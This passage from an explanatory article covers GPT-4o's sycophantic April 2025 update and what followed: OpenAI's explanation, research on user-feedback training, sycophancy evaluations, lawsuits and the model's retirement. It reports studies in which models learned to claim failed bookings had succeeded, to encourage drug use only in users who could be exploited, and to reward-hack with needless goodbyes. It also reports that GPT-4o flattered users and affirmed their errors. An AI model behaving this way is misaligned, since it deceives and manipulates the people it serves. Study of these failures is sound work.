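The April update probably never reached developers through the chatgpt-4o-latest alias. On the day of release, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the new version was available only in ChatGPT and not yet to developers. OpenAI had mentioned the API in its March release note, but did not mention it in the April note or in either of its explanations of the update. The alias may also have lagged ChatGPT by about two weeks earlier in the year, and OpenAI began withdrawing this update after four days. The Decoder wrote on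 26 April that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, but this may just repeat OpenAI's general description of the alias. The evidence is not conclusive, and OpenAI has not settled the question.

Anyone who wanted to study the model had to use ChatGPT itself during those few days. The system prompt changed partway through, and memory may have affected the answers. After the rollback, only OpenAI could test the model.

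### How good the explanation is

OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and published no experiment that separated the causes. A simple experiment would be to retrain the update without the thumbs signal but otherwise unchanged, then compare how often the two models flatter people or agree with their mistakes. Repeating this for memory and fresher data would show how much each contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that teams inside OpenAI examined what went into HH and reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They did not report any measurements supporting this.

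Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta came close to running the missing experiment on a different chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), they trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on a reward model that predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) stayed fixed. They then tested the versions on Meta AI users, with at least a million prompts for each.

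| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise took hearts from about 0.10% to 0.128% of answers. The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while the length hardly changed. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and the most heavily trained version began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted.

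This supports the central part of OpenAI's explanation. A modest weight on user reactions changed a model's personality and lowered its helpfulness score, yet the live test still looked like a success when judged by heart reactions. But Han and colleagues did not measure whether the model agreed more with false or harmful statements. Their model also tended to close conversations, whereas OpenAI's testers complained that HH prolonged them. The bad habits a model learns from user feedback seem to depend on when and why people give it.

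Agreement with false beliefs is the subject of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They start from a standard idealised result for reinforcement learning that also penalises the model for moving too far from where it began:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, *r* is the answer's reward, and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the flattering one by *e* raised to β times the difference in reward (the flattering answer's minus the other's). In the invented example, that difference is −0.1 at a ratings weight of 0.2 and +0.1 at a weight of 0.6. If the model originally flattered half the time and β is 10, it ends up flattering 27% of the time at the lower weight and 73% at the higher. If β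 is 30, the figures are 5% and 95%. A higher β therefore strengthens the combined reward's preference, whether for or against flattery.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest. So a reward that scores correction higher does hold sycophancy down, as OpenAI said its primary signal had been doing. However,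 the experiment did not use thumbs ratings, and it tested short factual questions rather than, for example, requests for praise of a business plan.

Research published five months before the update had shown that training a model on thumbs ratings can make it behave harmfully. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations started from about 128,000 prompts and covered four settings, including therapy-style talk and help with bookings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. For example, the model learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when told about an error.

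In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging things like drug use. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to prevent harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure and used another language model to play the users giving the ratings, so the figure is not an estimate for ChatGPT. The experiment does show that ratings from a small minority can teach a model to treat that minority differently.

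Standard sycophancy benchmarks often showed no change in Williams and colleagues' manipulative models, and they showed no difference when 2% of users were gameable. The April model would probably have been much easier to catch because it flattered people so openly. VentureBeat quoted Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it. For subtler cases, Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting answers to the kinds of prompts used in training. In practice, only the company that trained the model can do this.

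## After the rollback: later tests, lawsuits and retirement

The flattering April version was in use for less than a week, but GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. For most users, the restored version's behaviour over those three months mattered more than the few days in April.

### Sycophancy in the restored model

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report OpenAI published the day GPT-5 launched, compares GPT-4o with its successors. In the offline test, each model answered a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could draw out a bad response, and OpenAI scored the answers for sycophancy. OpenAI also compared GPT-4o with gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced it, using random samples of answers to real users in early A/B tests.

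| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Sycophancy in live traffic, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "most recent" version | 0.145 | (baseline) |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | Not reported |

The restored GPT-4o was still considerably more sycophantic than the model that replaced it, by OpenAI's own measure. How often it flattered people is unclear, because OpenAI did not explain what a score of 0.145 means and gave the live figures only as relative changes. A 69% drop could mean a fall from 10 sycophantic answers per 1,000 to about 3, or from 200 to 62. OpenAI also gave no score for the withdrawn April version, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the rollback helped.

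The test may make GPT-5 look somewhat less sycophantic than it is. OpenAI had scored the new models' answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. If the test used a similar grader, GPT-5 had been trained to do well on it, unlike GPT-4o. The live samples guard against unrepresentative prompts, but they would not reveal flattery that the grader overlooked.

OpenAI also gave a reason to expect that the problem would outlast the rollback. It had adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in ChatGPT, but acknowledged that system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does. Developers who called chatgpt-4o-latest would not have received the adjustment, because the alias came without ChatGPT's system prompt.

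According to OpenAI's release note of 3 October 2025, ChatGPT would now send messages that showed acute distress to an updated GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a model that doesn't reason before answering. OpenAI had already been sending such messages to its reasoning models. GPT-4o fits that description of a model that doesn't reason first, so people who had chosen it would sometimes have received answers from GPT-5.

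### The promises of May 2025

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to explain its updates more fully. On 30 July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials, pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had carried out its corrective actions. The company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

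Eight days later, OpenAI supplied part of what was missing by publishing GPT-5's sycophancy scores in the model's system card. It had run the tests as promised but did not state what score would have stopped the launch, so the results could inform the decision without constraining it. A later addendum on sensitive conversations introduced more evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and reported that the October update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. Those figures compare two versions of GPT-5 and do not cover GPT-4o.

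The promise to block releases is harder to check, since a company that blocks a model has little reason to announce it. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that it had released less than a week before to improve the length of answers. Its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, whereas in April OpenAI had needed users' screenshots to catch the problem. But the faulty o4-mini version had still passed review before its release, so the episode does not show that OpenAI would block a release over a model's behaviour.

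OpenAI's release notes have improved, though not evenly. In March 2026 it wrote that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". A month earlier it admitted that it had accidentally shortened one model's thinking time in January, and restored it. Both notes are far more informative than "Bug fixes and performance improvements", from August 2024. Others are still vague, such as the February 2026 note in which OpenAI promised answers "more measured and grounded in tone". The notes on tone and personality do not include sycophancy scores, so readers can learn what OpenAI meant to change but not whether the model flatters more or less.

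### The lawsuits

On 26 August 2025 the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The family alleges that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it did requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

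OpenAI responded the same day with a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. It wrote that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse".

Seven more cases had followed by mid-November, when the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the California courts to handle all eight together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces their motion with a warning that the motion is partisan. Five of the cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and in the other three the plaintiffs are suing over harm to themselves.

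The motion alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn people of the risks. It also alleges that several design features made users psychologically dependent on the product, including "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms and constant availability. The lawyers argued that the cases belonged together partly because they involved the same version of ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing plaintiffs, identifies the product as GPT-4o in its *Case Update*.

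Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted the request in *Order re: Petition for Coordination*, dated 3 February 2026. The order covers 12 cases. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raine family and First County Bank opposed it. The bank is suing as executor for a woman whose son killed her and then himself, and it alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the son's delusions. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI has failed to halt a second suit over the same deaths, involving the son's estate.

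In August 2026 a different judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These rulings concern how the courts will manage the litigation, and neither judge decided whether GPT-4o was defective or contributed to anyone's death.

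Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. Their complaints extend beyond GPT-4o to children's data and the behaviour of autonomous agents.

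Four private suits followed on the same day. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes three of them, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two by people who say months of conversations with ChatGPT led to psychosis. It expects them to join the coordinated GPT-4o cases.

The April update can explain very little of this. OpenAI withdrew it within days, so allegations about months of conversation must concern versions before or after it. OpenAI's published comparison somewhat supports the plaintiffs, because it indicates that GPT-4o was still more sycophantic than a model OpenAI was able to build a few months later. But the comparison does not establish that agreeable answers caused a particular death or delusion, which would depend on the individual conversations and the person's other circumstances.

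Outside experts will also be unable to test the versions of GPT-4o that ChatGPT ran in 2025, so they will depend on saved conversations and whatever internal records OpenAI is required to hand over. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect those records to run to terabytes.

### Removal from ChatGPT

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users valued its conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. Some had built their working routines around it, and others treated it as a confidant or romantic partner.

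On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement. It said some subscribers had complained that they needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

In November 2025, according to VentureBeat, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon, though he later apologised for the wording. He took the protest as evidence against the model, arguing that it was so good at pleasing people that they fought to keep it even though it was prone to sycophancy and to reinforcing delusions.

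This has some merit, since ratings from users who enjoyed flattery had helped cause the April failure. But people also defend products that serve them well. A novelist who found GPT-4o more helpful for writing and a lonely person who heard from it only what they wanted to hear could have posted the same hashtag. Telling them apart would require evidence of how using the model affected them, which the strength of their attachment doesn't provide.

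OpenAI explained the retirement by saying that it had built what users liked about GPT-4o into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with better support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. It did not mention sycophancy or the lawsuits among its reasons.

The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because by then only paying subscribers could choose it, and they had to select it in place of the default. The figure could also represent about 100,000 people, if a seventh of the more than 700 million weekly users OpenAI claimed in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' motion, used ChatGPT on a given day. That is still a small share of the total, and keeping an old model running costs money.

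OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the removal. This was short notice, given that OpenAI had, according to VentureBeat, publicly committed to substantial warning before any future removal. Later that year OpenAI gave subscribers 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular purpose).

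### The end of the alias and its successors

OpenAI gave developers more warning, notifying them on 18 November 2025 that it would shut down chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026. VentureBeat, citing emails to customers, gave the shutdown date as 16 February. The name had been misleading since August 2025, when the model it referred to stopped being ChatGPT's default.

On 13 February, four days before the alias closed, OpenAI wrote in its ChatGPT notes that there were "no API changes at this time". This was true of the dated GPT-4o snapshots, which remained available, and OpenAI had announced the alias's closure separately. But a developer who read only the ChatGPT notes could reasonably have concluded that the alias was not about to close.

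OpenAI recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as the replacement. According to VentureBeat, it cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 2.25 cents, down from 6.5 cents with chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI shut down the replacement on 23 July 2026, so developers who had waited until February to switch had to move again after about five months.

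| Alias | Released | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.1-chat-latest | 13 November 2025 | 23 July 2026 |
| gpt-5.2-chat-latest | 11 December 2025 | 10 August 2026 |
| gpt-5.3-chat-latest | 3 March 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
| chat-latest | 5 May 2026 | None announced |

The numbered aliases were a partial improvement on chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI could still replace the model behind each name, as its changelog records for GPT-5.2 in February and GPT-5.3 in March, but each new generation got a new name. OpenAI removed that limit with chat-latest, which can now switch to a new generation under the same name.

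OpenAI's chat-latest is more useful in some respects than the GPT-4o alias was. Its mid-2026 documentation page lists support for function calling and structured outputs, and prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The only version listed is chat-latest itself, so researchers still can't return to an earlier one.

The alias chat-latest originally pointed to the latest Instant model, the fast model ChatGPT uses for everyday questions. Since August 2026, OpenAI has described it as the latest model available to paying subscribers, so researchers can no longer assume that it is the model free users get.

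Two general-purpose GPT-4o snapshots remain in the API, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The original May 2024 version had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026. OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining two on 14 January 2027 and recommends gpt-6-luna, a small and inexpensive model, as their replacement. It announced this on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, on a page where it also promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI cites neither reason there, and a developer on its community forum has complained that the shutdown comes "without required notice".
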